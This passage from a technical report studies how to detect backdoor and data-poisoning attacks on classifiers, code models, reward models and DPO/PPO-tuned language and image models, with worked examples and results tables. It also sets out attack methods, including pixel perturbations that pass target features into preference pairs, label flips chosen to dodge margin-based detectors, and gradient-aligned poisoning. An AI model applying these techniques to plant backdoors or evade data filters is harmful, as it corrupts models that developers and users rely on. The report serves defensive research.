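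Subtle triggers are another difficulty because the representations of poisoned and clean images may not separate well. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of changing a single pixel in images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues replaced the two groups with a single direction. Take one class with $n$ training examples, and let $h_i$ be the activations of example $i$ in one of the later layers. Subtract the class average $\bar h$ from each, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector $v$ of this matrix is the direction, of length one, along which the centred points are most spread out. Each example's outlier score is its squared projection onto that direction:

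$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class and trains a new network on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the defender's upper bound on the number of poisoned examples.

For a small worked example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a class contains four clean points and one poisoned one:

- clean: $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$
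- poisoned: $(5,0)$

The average of the five points is $(1,0)$. Subtracting it gives $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ for the clean points and $(4,0)$ for the poisoned one. The squares of the first coordinate sum to 24, the squares of the second sum to 4, and the products of the two coordinates sum to 0. The points therefore vary most along the first axis, so $v=(1,0)$. The clean points score 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the poisoned point scores 16.

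The direction $v$ picks out the poison here because the poison itself creates most of the spread. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the clean and poisoned averages, then the covariance matrix of the whole class, which records the spread in every direction, is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

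The last term adds variance only along the gap. In the worked example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the gap is 5, so the poison adds $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 25 = 4$ to the variance along the first axis, where the clean points contribute 0.8.

The formula also shows why the method struggles when poison is scarce, since the extra variance shrinks with $\varepsilon$. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction separates the two populations almost completely if

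$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. At 5% poison, the gap has to be about 11 times $\sigma$. At 0.5%, it has to be about 35 times. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can work with smaller gaps, but without this guarantee.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added a small trigger, such as a coloured pixel or an X, to images from one class and relabelled those images as another. In one experiment, adding marked planes to the bird class hardly moved the class average but raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613.

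Across the eight attacks in the main results, backdoors planted with 250 poisoned images worked on 74% to 99.8% of triggered test images. One round of removal left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisoned images, and at most 7 when there were 500. After retraining, the networks rarely put triggered images in the attacker's class, at a rate less than one percentage point from that of a network trained on clean data.

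These poison rates are shares of the targeted class. The 250 poisoned images are 5% of their class but only about 0.5% of the whole training set, which makes the attacks look closer in scale to those on preference data. Removing 375 images from each of the ten classes to catch those 250 also discards at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean data, though this didn't noticeably hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10.

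### When clean data varies more than the poison

A small change to the worked example makes the spectral score fail. Suppose the clean points vary widely in some harmless respect and are now $(1,10)$, $(1,-10)$, $(-1,10)$ and $(-1,-10)$, while the poisoned point is still $(5,0)$. After centering, the squares of the second coordinate add up to 400, against 24 for the first, so $v$ becomes $(0,1)$. Every clean point scores 100 and the poisoned point scores 0, so a defender who removes the highest-scoring points will delete clean data and keep the poison.

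*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) found that this commonly happens in real networks. To correct for it, the method rescales the activations so that the clean data has the same variance in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, dividing the second coordinate by 10 returns the clean points to their original positions, and the poisoned point stands out again.

Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The mixture's covariance includes the variance that the poison added, so whitening with it shrinks the direction that would reveal the poison. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which a small share of outliers cannot shift far. In one attack with 125 poisoned images, whitening with the robust estimate removed 124 of them, compared with none when using the ordinary covariance.

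The theoretical guarantee for robust estimation requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but SPECTRE had only about 5,000 images per class for 4,096 dimensions. It therefore first projects the activations onto the $k$ directions of greatest spread. No fixed $k$ worked for every attack, because a small $k$ can exclude the direction that separates the poison and a large one makes the covariance estimate inaccurate. SPECTRE tries a range of values and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score. It also compares these averages across classes to find the one under attack.

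The final step is the outlier score. Let $\tilde h_i$ be a whitened activation and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened activations in the class, including the poisoned ones. The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right).$$

If there were no poison and the estimates were exact, $\tilde\Sigma$ would be the identity matrix $I$. $Q$ gives extra weight to directions in which the variance exceeds that of clean data. With $\alpha=0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of $\tilde h_i$ divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the direction of greatest variance. The paper uses $\alpha=4$ throughout, which helps when the poison is spread over a few directions.

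The researchers compared SPECTRE with the spectral method and a version of activation clustering on CIFAR-10. Some of their attacks split the poisoned images into two or three sets, each with a different trigger, then used all the triggers together at test time. This spreads the poison over several directions. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in per cent, after they removed the images each defence flagged and retrained the network.

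| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| One periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |
| Two periodic patterns, split | 125 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 0.0 |

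With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, both older defences made the backdoor stronger, presumably because they removed clean images, so the poison made up a larger share of what remained. The clustering figures probably understate how well that method works. Hayase and colleagues helped it choose the suspicious group, but then removed a fixed number of images from that group at random, whereas the original method would have removed or relabelled the whole group.

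The spectral method's failure with 250 poisoned images here is also odd, because Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of the poison at that number. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and similar networks, but different triggers and pairs of classes. The method's success evidently depends a great deal on details that the attacker chooses.

SPECTRE did equally well against clean-label poison, in which the attacker distorts correctly labelled images to make them hard to recognise, then adds a mark in each corner. The network learns to rely on the marks because the rest of the image is little help. SPECTRE removed all 62 poisoned images in every version of the attack, while the spectral method removed none and clustering removed between 2 and 5. Poison with correct labels can therefore still be visible in the activations if the attack depends on the network learning a strong trigger.

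### Distance from clean data

A defender who does have some clean examples can skip robust estimation and measure directly how far a new input lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for the fact that clean data varies more in some directions than in others. For activations $f(x)$, and with $c$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance of the clean activations, it is

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-c)}.$$

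In the stretched example, the clean points have mean $(0,0)$ and variances of 1 and 100. Each clean point has a distance of $\sqrt{1+1}\approx 1.4$, and the poisoned point has a distance of 5. By ordinary straight-line distance, the clean points are about twice as far out as the poisoned one.

The earlier methods search a training set for poison, but Mahalanobis distance can also help someone who has downloaded a finished model to check inputs one by one. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used it this way in *DUP* on text classifiers, including ones built from the language models LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They trained the classifiers on data that was 20% poisoned. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style.

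The score depends heavily on which layers are used to compute it. DUP uses the clean examples to find the three layers that best separate the ordinary classes, then combines the distances from those layers. On film reviews with LLaMA, this gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 for the four triggers. When the trigger was a rare word, DAN, an older detector that uses distances from all layers, fell from 0.91 on the small language model BERT to 0.62 on LLaMA. The early layers seem to be the problem. With the same trigger on LLaMA, DUP's full detector scored 0.51 using the first half of the layers, barely better than guessing, and 0.90 using the second half.

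The full detector adds a second score, based on how the activations change from one layer to the next. Hu and colleagues report that, at a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean inputs, it rejected 7.6% of them on LLaMA with the rare-word trigger and missed 32% of the poisoned inputs, despite an AUROC of 0.94. On Qwen, it missed only 0.4% of the poisoned inputs.

### What each method needs

The four methods require different things from the defender. The table gives the smallest amount of poison at which each method succeeded in the experiments above.

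| Method | Class labels | The poisoned training set | Enough poison to detect | Clean reference sample | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | Yes | 10% of a class | No | A way to judge the two groups, ideally retraining |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Yes | 5% of a class, though not for every trigger | No | An upper bound on the amount of poison |
| SPECTRE | Yes | Yes | About 1% of a class | No | An estimate of the amount of poison |
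| Mahalanobis distance, as in DUP | Only to choose layers | No | No minimum, if the model has learned the backdoor | Yes | The poisoned model's activations |

Sorting examples by class label removes most of the harmless variation before the search begins. Poisoned reviews full of praise stand out among reviews labelled negative, but they would look normal if reviews of both labels were mixed together.

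The first three methods also require training a network on the suspect data before inspection, and they look for a pattern shared by many poisoned examples, so a single one would give them almost nothing to find. Mahalanobis distance can flag a single input, but it only measures how much that input differs from the reference sample. A harmless input, such as a review in an unusual dialect, may also score highly.

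The spectral method and SPECTRE require the defender to specify how much of the data is poisoned, which a real defender seldom knows. A defender who guesses too low leaves poison in the data, and one who guesses too high discards clean examples. If the dataset is clean, every example these methods remove is a false positive.

### Where these methods stand on language models

Recent tests on language models that write text, where there are no class labels to sort by, give mixed results. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CUBE, which clusters examples by their hidden activations, much as activation clustering does. They used question-and-answer data for fine-tuning Llama-2 7B and poisoned 10% of it with four kinds of trigger. Every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click a malicious link.

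CUBE found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in all 16 combinations of trigger and dataset, but its F1 scores were only 31% to 71% because it also flagged many clean examples. On one of the four datasets, it typically caught every poisoned example with an F1 of around 40%, which means that only about a quarter of the flagged examples were poisoned. At a 10% poison rate, filtering would then discard around a third of the clean data, which may be more than some developers can spare. After filtering, the backdoor never worked, and the model's accuracy fell by less than five percentage points in every case.

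Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of poison and found that clustering works less well when poisoned examples are very scarce or form the majority. Clustering could not run at all on the smallest datasets. Their own method, GradSentry, examines each example separately. It computes the example's gradient, meaning the change that training on it would make to the weights of the model's output layer, and measures how evenly this change is spread over different directions. The spread tends to be more even for poisoned examples. GradSentry found every poisoned example in the main tests, with F1 scores between 70% and 99.9%.

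The attacks in these tests are relatively easy to detect because the poisoned examples share both a trigger and an identical ending. Detecting such attacks may not even require looking inside the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, compare the words of the answers instead. They find that poisoned answers form tight clusters while clean ones are scattered, and report better detection than earlier methods on translation and question answering.

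Whether the spectral signature defence works can depend on its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, 2025) tested it on language models for code, varying the number of singular vectors, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the activations. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one attack with 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time after filtering with better ones.

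A defender would have trouble finding those better settings. Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model after each attempt and measuring how often the backdoor still worked, which requires knowing the trigger. They also found that the share of poison removed is only weakly related to whether the backdoor survives. They propose a measure that takes less computation and correlates better with backdoor survival, but no single configuration was best for every attack.

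The weakest detection results come from poison with no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) replaced secure programs in a training set with insecure ones that do the same job, and left the task descriptions unchanged. The models were small by current standards, and the training set had about 1,200 examples. Even with 20% of the examples poisoned, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. On clean data, the spectral method flagged 10% of the examples, and one version of activation clustering flagged 61%.

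This fits the explanation for why the methods worked on classifiers. If no single feature predicts the poisoned answers, training has no such feature to amplify, and the network may represent insecure code as just another way of writing the same program. A security scanner that searches code for known weaknesses without a neural network reached an F1 of 0.70 on the same data.

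## What changes when the poison is in a comparison and not a class label?

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all first sort the training examples by class, but preference data has no classes to sort by. A label only records which of two answers won, so if the winner is always listed first, every pair has the same label.

Wu and colleagues faced this problem when they tried spectral signatures on preference data. For each pair, they joined the embeddings of the two answers end to end, with the winner's first (an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text). They then treated the whole dataset as one class, which brought back all the harmless variation that sorting by class removes. For example, a question about tax and a request for a poem differ far more than an honest and a dishonest verdict on the same two answers.

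The loss function shows how much is left for a detector to find. Except where a paper is named, the derivations below were done for this report, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

### A flipped label reverses a difference

The layer that produces a reward model's score is often linear, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the standard recipe described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), training and scoring use only the output at the last token. If $h$ is the activation vector there, the reward is

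$$r = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards, so $b$ cancels:

$$L = -\log\sigma(w\cdot d), \qquad d = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}.$$

Suppose the encoder (all the layers below the head) is frozen, and training changes only $w$ and $b$. The network computes $h$ from the prompt and one answer, without the label, so flipping the label leaves both activation vectors unchanged. The flip only swaps which vector counts as chosen and which as rejected, which turns $d$ into $-d$.

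A dataset with flipped labels contains the same activation vectors as the clean one, so a detector that examines answers one at a time, or pairs without regard to the winner, cannot detect the flip. Concatenating the two vectors adds little, because the result carries the same information as their sum and difference, and the flip changes only the sign of the difference.

Flipping a label also shifts the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ by exactly $d$, whatever the current value of $w$. The gradient is $-(1-\sigma(w\cdot d))\,d$ with the true label and $\sigma(w\cdot d)\,d$ with the false one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves the corresponding identity for DPO with log-linear policies, a simplified kind of policy built on fixed features, where each flip shifts the gradient by $\beta$ times the difference in features.

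An honest annotator who misreads the same pair produces the same $-d$ and the same shift, so a detector cannot distinguish malice from error using a single pair's activations and label. It has to rely on a pattern across many pairs, or on how strongly a label contradicts the rest of the data.

### How many flipped pairs stand out

The natural suspicion score is the projection of $d$ on $w$, which is the margin by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. A very negative margin means the label strongly contradicts the model's scores. Suppose the margins of clean pairs are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. If the attacker flips pairs at random, the margins of the flipped pairs have mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation.

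The AUROC of 0.76 overstates how useful the method is for finding flipped pairs. To flag only 1% of clean pairs, the defender sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the clean mean, at −1.83. Only about 9% of the flipped pairs fall below it. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200 flipped, the defender would catch about 18 of the flipped pairs and wrongly flag 98 clean ones.

The two groups overlap because human preferences are noisy. In this example, 31% of the clean pairs have negative margins. That share determines how well the detector can do, as long as both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

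| Clean pairs with a negative margin | Flipped pairs caught at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 0.64 |
| 31% | 9% | 0.76 |
| 25% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.97 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.99 |

Real preference data seems to belong in the upper half of the table. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public preference data and averaged their margins for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports the same 25% for this dataset and 20% for a dataset of summaries.

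Many low-margin pairs are probably ordinary labeling mistakes. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to relabel a separate validation set, its labels matched the originals on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. A low margin is therefore weak evidence of an attack, because a defender looking there for flipped labels would also find many natural errors. Removing or correcting these pairs may still improve the model. In *RLTHF*, DPO models did better when the researchers reversed all the labels that conflicted with their model's predictions.

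Some honest labels may not reflect a stable opinion. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify their choices. On some trials, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. They also agreed with the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time.

The attacker can exploit the overlap by choosing which pairs to flip. A pair with a clean margin of $m$ has a margin of $-m$ after the flip, so the threshold at −1.83 catches it only if the clean margin was above 1.83. An attacker who avoids those pairs still has 91% of the dataset to choose from. RankPoison also keeps only pairs whose two answers get similar scores, though for a different reason. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO flips the pairs with the largest margins, which should be the easiest to catch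 with this threshold.

Spectral signatures do no better in this example. The products $dd^{\top}$ are the same for $d$ and $-d$, so a flip affects the covariance only by moving the mean. If $\mu$ is the mean of the clean differences and the attacker flips a random share $\varepsilon$, the covariance grows by

$$4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu\mu^{\top}.$$

At a 2% poison rate, the flipped comparisons add about 0.02 to a variance of 1 along $w$. Their average is one standard deviation from the clean average, but the sufficient condition that Tran and colleagues proved for classifiers would require a gap of about 17 standard deviations.

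A test of the whole dataset is more likely to detect poisoning than a test of each pair, but it would not identify the flipped pairs. Flipping 2% of the labels lowers the average margin from 0.5 to 0.48. With 10,000 pairs, that is about two standard errors, enough to raise suspicion if the defender knows what the clean average should be. Wu found a similar pattern in trained reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but statistical tests could detect the corruption given several trained models or a known-clean reference.

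### What fine-tuning the encoder can change

Developers normally fine-tune the whole network, so the activations come to depend on the labels. This could make the poison easier or harder to detect.

If the flipped pairs share a trigger, the encoder can learn to represent it strongly, as the film-review classifier did with the signature. The poisoned pairs could then move away from the clean ones. A frozen encoder would represent the trigger only as well as it did before training.

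If the flipped pairs have nothing in common, the encoder can fit them only by memorising each one. As it does, their margins rise towards those of clean pairs, and the contradiction a detector relies on disappears. The negative margins that Wang and colleagues found suggest that ordinary training stops well before that point, at least for a large share of the contradictory labels.

A defender may need activations from both before and after fine-tuning. The earlier activations preserve the contradiction between a false label and the rest of the data, while a shared trigger is most likely to show in the later ones. Training on one half of the dataset and scoring the other would also prevent the model from memorising the examples being scored, although both halves would still contain poison.

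### How far a trigger must move the activations

Triggers do leave a trace in the activations that the reward head reads. Suppose that adding a trigger changes an answer's activation vector from $h$ to $h'$ and raises its reward by $\Delta$. Then

$$w\cdot(h'-h)=\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|h'-h\| \ge \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|}.$$

When the trigger raises the reward by $\Delta$, the activations move exactly $\Delta/\|w\|$ along $w$, and they may also move in other directions. For example, if $w$ has length 2 and the trigger raises the reward by 3, the activations must move 1.5 units along $w$. An attacker can't avoid this movement without changing the head or the trigger's effect on the score.

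However, every good answer also lies far along $w$, because the model gives high scores to answers that do. Suppose clean rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. An average answer with the trigger then scores 1.5 standard deviations above the clean mean, and about 7% of clean answers score higher. If the trigger raised every answer's score by the same amount, a threshold that flagged the top 1% of clean answers would catch only 20% of triggered ones. Similarly, few poisoned pairs were in the high-reward tail in Duan and colleagues' attack on image generators.

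Reversing a preference can take an even smaller change. The trigger is in the prompt, so it affects the scores of both answers. An equal shift in both scores cancels out, so the trigger has to shift them by different amounts. In the cola example, the plain picnic list scored 2 and the advertisement scored 1. A trigger could lower the list to 1.4 and raise the advertisement to 1.6, and neither score would look unusual. To notice the reversal, a defender would have to compare the same two answers with and without the trigger, or already know which one should win.

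The trigger may also move the activations in directions that do not affect the score. Those movements could be large, as they were in many poisoned classifiers, but the arithmetic does not require them. The bound applies only to the layer that feeds into the head.

### Separable activations can still be hard to find

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, states a more general result about backdoors. The paper studies language models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and the attacker controls the whole training process. The last step is a linear readout, which gives each possible answer $y$ a row of weights $W_y$ and picks the answer with the largest $W_y\cdot h$. Parekh's proposition concerns any backdoor that sometimes works in a model that is sometimes right without the trigger. It holds that the direction

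$$v = W_{\text{target}} - W_{\text{correct}}$$

linearly separates at least one triggered activation vector from one clean one.

For a single question, the attacker's answer wins when the trigger is present, so $v\cdot h$ is positive, and the correct answer wins when it is absent, so $v\cdot h$ is negative. In a reward model, $w$ has the same role as $v$. If $d$ is the harmful answer's activation vector minus the safe one's, then $w\cdot d$ is positive with the trigger and negative without it.

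This guarantee covers only one triggered vector and one clean vector, and Parekh describes it as a floor. The direction also only restates the model's decision. A clean reward model that prefers the first answer for one prompt and the second for another also has differences on both sides of zero. To use $v$ or $w$ to detect a backdoor, the defender must know which inputs contain the trigger or which answers are correct.

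The existence of a separating direction is even less informative in high dimensions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 4,000 points in general position into any two groups, such as prompts with an odd number of letters and prompts with an even number. A computer can easily find the boundary for a given set of labels, but without labels there are an enormous number of possible splits and no obvious reason to prefer the one that isolates the poison.

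In Parekh's experiments, detection depended heavily on labels. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a linear probe trained on examples marked as clean or triggered reached an AUROC of 1.00, while three methods without such labels scored 0.001, 0.086 and 0.47. The method that scored 0.001 measured distance from the centre of the data, and it ranked nearly every triggered input as less suspicious than the clean ones. The paper describes this score as near chance, but chance is 0.5. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.999, but a defender without labelled examples would not have known to do that. The ranking may have been inverted because the attack pulls triggered activations into a tight cluster, as Parekh observed in smaller models.

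Some evidence suggests that the choice of representation also matters for reward models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested one of Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward models, trained with 10% poisoned data. The researchers added the trigger to pairs that the model had ranked correctly, kept those where the ranking reversed, and trained a small classifier to distinguish these triggered pairs from the originals. The classifier's input was the size of the difference between the two answers' layer 12 activations, each averaged over the answer's tokens.

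On Anthropic's data, the classifier had an AUROC of only 0.61 with raw activations, but 0.98 when the researchers first passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. On a dataset of factual questions, raw activations were enough for 0.96. The poor result on Anthropic's data doesn't contradict the bound, because the activations came from layer 12, in the middle of the network and well before the layer that the reward head reads. It does mean that a trace can be present but hard to read in raw activations, even with labelled examples of the trigger at work.

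### How the poison reaches a PPO or DPO policy

During PPO, the policy never trains on the poisoned pairs. Leaving out PPO's safeguards against large changes, each answer $y$ that the policy writes to a prompt $x$ moves its weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $A$ measures how much better than expected the answer scored. The attacker's chosen and rejected answers don't appear in this expression. They affect only $A$, through the reward model.

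In DPO, the poisoned answers enter the update directly. If $m$ is the margin between the two implicit rewards, each pair moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

A flipped label swaps $y_c$ and $y_r$, so the update raises the probability of the answer an honest annotator would have rejected, relative to the one they would have chosen.

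With PPO, the reward model is the network that fits the preference pairs, so a defender should look there. PPO doesn't train the policy to represent flipped pairs differently from clean ones, so clustering the preference data by the policy's activations may reveal nothing even if the policy has a backdoor. A DPO policy fits the pairs itself, and a defender who also has the reference model can calculate each pair's implicit margin. But that margin sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in each answer instead of coming from a single $w$ and $h$, so the picture of a reversed difference is exact only for simplified policies such as log-linear ones.

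RLHF and DPO may also differ in how far the same poison can push the policy. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* compares them mathematically, using linear rewards and log-linear policies. Its results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, and more so the further the attacker's target is from that reference. The analysis covers simplified models, though, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that carefully chosen poison worked on real DPO models when it made up only a small share of the data.

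Experiments do not always keep the routes separate. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning that came before both the reward model and PPO. They report that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. But the policies in their main experiments had trained on the attacker's chosen answers before PPO began, so any trace a detector finds in them may come from supervised fine-tuning.

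## Do these methods find poisoned pairs in preference data?

These methods mostly failed to find poisoned pairs in the few tests published so far. The best of six detectors found 6.4% of the poisoned pairs in one image dataset at a false positive rate of 1%. In a second image study, three outlier detectors did about as well as random removal, or much worse. Spectral signatures made no significant difference to an attack that flipped 0.3% of a text reward model's labels. But none of these tests covers a defender reading the activations of a text reward model that has learned a shared trigger from its training pairs, which is the case most like the successful work on classifiers.

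### Fruit bowls with the features of strawberries

Duan and colleagues ran the most detailed test. Their attack, BadReward, targets models that generate images from written prompts. Developers also tune these models on preference pairs, each made up of two images. The attacker chooses an ordinary trigger and a concept to appear with it in the image, such as strawberries when a prompt mentions fruit, or blood when it mentions a traffic accident.

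For each poisoned pair, the attacker generates a good image and a poor one, neither of which shows the concept, plus a target image $x_t$ that does. The target image never enters the dataset. It only supplies the features to imitate, meaning the numbers that an image encoder $g$ computes for it. Starting from the good image $x_b$, the attacker searches for an image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_b\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

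The constraint allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered image still looks like a good picture of a fruit bowl, but its features resemble those of strawberries. The attacker submits it alongside the poor image, and honest annotators prefer it because it is the better picture.

The reward models in these experiments use a frozen, publicly available encoder, and training adjusts only a small network on top of it. That network learns to give high scores to strawberry-like features when the prompt mentions fruit. The attacker has to know which encoder the developer uses, but doesn't need to control the labels.

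Duan and colleagues mixed poisoned pairs into a public dataset of 44,900 pairs at a rate of 2%. They tested six combinations of trigger and concept on two reward models. When the prompt contained the trigger, clean reward models scored the image with the concept higher in 8% to 56% of test pairs, and poisoned models did so in 88% to 100%. Most strikingly, one reward model preferred bloody accident scenes in 8% of pairs when clean and 90% when poisoned.

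The poisoning also affected the image generators. The researchers tuned two of them, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the concept appeared in 41% to 97% of images made from triggered prompts, compared with 2% to 27% for clean generators. Both failures involved making Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in an anime style, which the clean model never did in 256 attempts. DPO raised the rate to 16% and GRPO to only 2%, as expected if reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already produces.

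People rarely noticed anything wrong with the poisoned images. In a blind study of 120 pairs, each reviewed by three annotators, the annotators as a group flagged one altered image (0.83%) as anomalous, while individual annotators flagged between 0.83% and 7.5%. The study was small, and Duan and colleagues call its evidence limited.

### Six detectors and what they caught

The researchers then tried six ways to detect the poisoned pairs automatically. Four used the encoder's features, either of the chosen image alone or of the difference between the chosen and rejected images. These detectors measured how unusual the features were with Mahalanobis distance or with Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and treats items that become isolated after few splits as outliers. The other two used scores from a reward model trained only on clean pairs. They flagged pairs whose chosen image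 scored unusually low, or beat the rejected image by an unusually small margin.

| What the detector uses | Method | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the chosen image | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference in features | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
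| Difference in features | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Score of the chosen image | Low score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Difference in scores | Small or negative gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.808 missed more than 93% of the poison at a 1% false positive rate. Even this result may overstate how well it detects poison. The poisoned images came from one image generator, Flux.1, while the clean images came from 18, and Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may partly have been picking up this mismatch. When detection used the difference between the two images' features, the AUROC fell to 0.529, close to guessing. This fits their explanation, because subtracting one image's features from the other's would remove much of a generator's style if the attacker made both images with the same generator.

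Isolation Forest did worse than guessing, ranking the poisoned pairs as more ordinary than the clean ones. This can happen because the attack gives each poisoned image the features of a normal picture of something else. Only the combination of those features with a prompt that doesn't mention the concept is unusual, and the four feature detectors ignored the prompt. The reward scores take the prompt into account, but they were only slightly better than guessing at low false positive rates.

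Duan and colleagues did not run spectral signatures or SPECTRE because, they say, both assume mislabelled poison. That reason isn't conclusive, since SPECTRE removed every clean-label poisoned image in one set of classifier experiments. Those images all had visible marks in the corners, but BadReward's images for a given goal also share something, because the attack pulls them all towards the same concept. No one has tested whether a spectral method could pick out that shared direction among the ordinary variety of a preference dataset.

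### What the best filter would remove

In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, 200 of them poisoned, the best detector would remove about 13 poisoned pairs and 98 clean ones at a false positive rate of 1%. That leaves 187 poisoned pairs among 9,889, so the poison rate falls from 2% to 1.9%. The detector does better than chance, since removing the same number of pairs at random would catch about two poisoned ones, but the developer would still be training on almost the same data.

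A looser threshold helps only a little. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter would remove about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones, leaving a poison rate of 1.6%. That is probably still enough for the attack to work. When Duan and colleagues varied the amount of poison in a simpler version of the attack, where the attacker controlled the labels, the average score advantage of strawberry images had already reached its peak at 1.5%.

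### Correct answers that teach the wrong lesson

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. A typical poisoned pair has a photograph of a blue car and the question "What color is the car?" The chosen answer says blue and the rejected one says red, so both the text and the label are correct. The attacker alters only the pixels, again by at most 8 out of 255. After DPO training on enough of these pairs, the model says that red cars are blue, even in unaltered photographs.

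BadReward imitates the features of a target image, whereas this attack works on the training update. Let $T$ be the average margin by which the model favours the correct answer on photographs of red cars. A training step of size $\eta$ changes it to approximately

$$T_{\text{new}} \approx T - \eta\, g_t\cdot(g_c+g_p),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of $T$, and $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the gradients of the DPO loss on the clean and poisoned pairs. The attacker can't change $g_c$, but can adjust the pixels so that $g_p$ points in nearly the same direction as $g_t$. Each step on the poisoned pairs then lowers the margin, and once it is negative, the model prefers the wrong answer. The attacker finally keeps the pairs that should lower the margin most.

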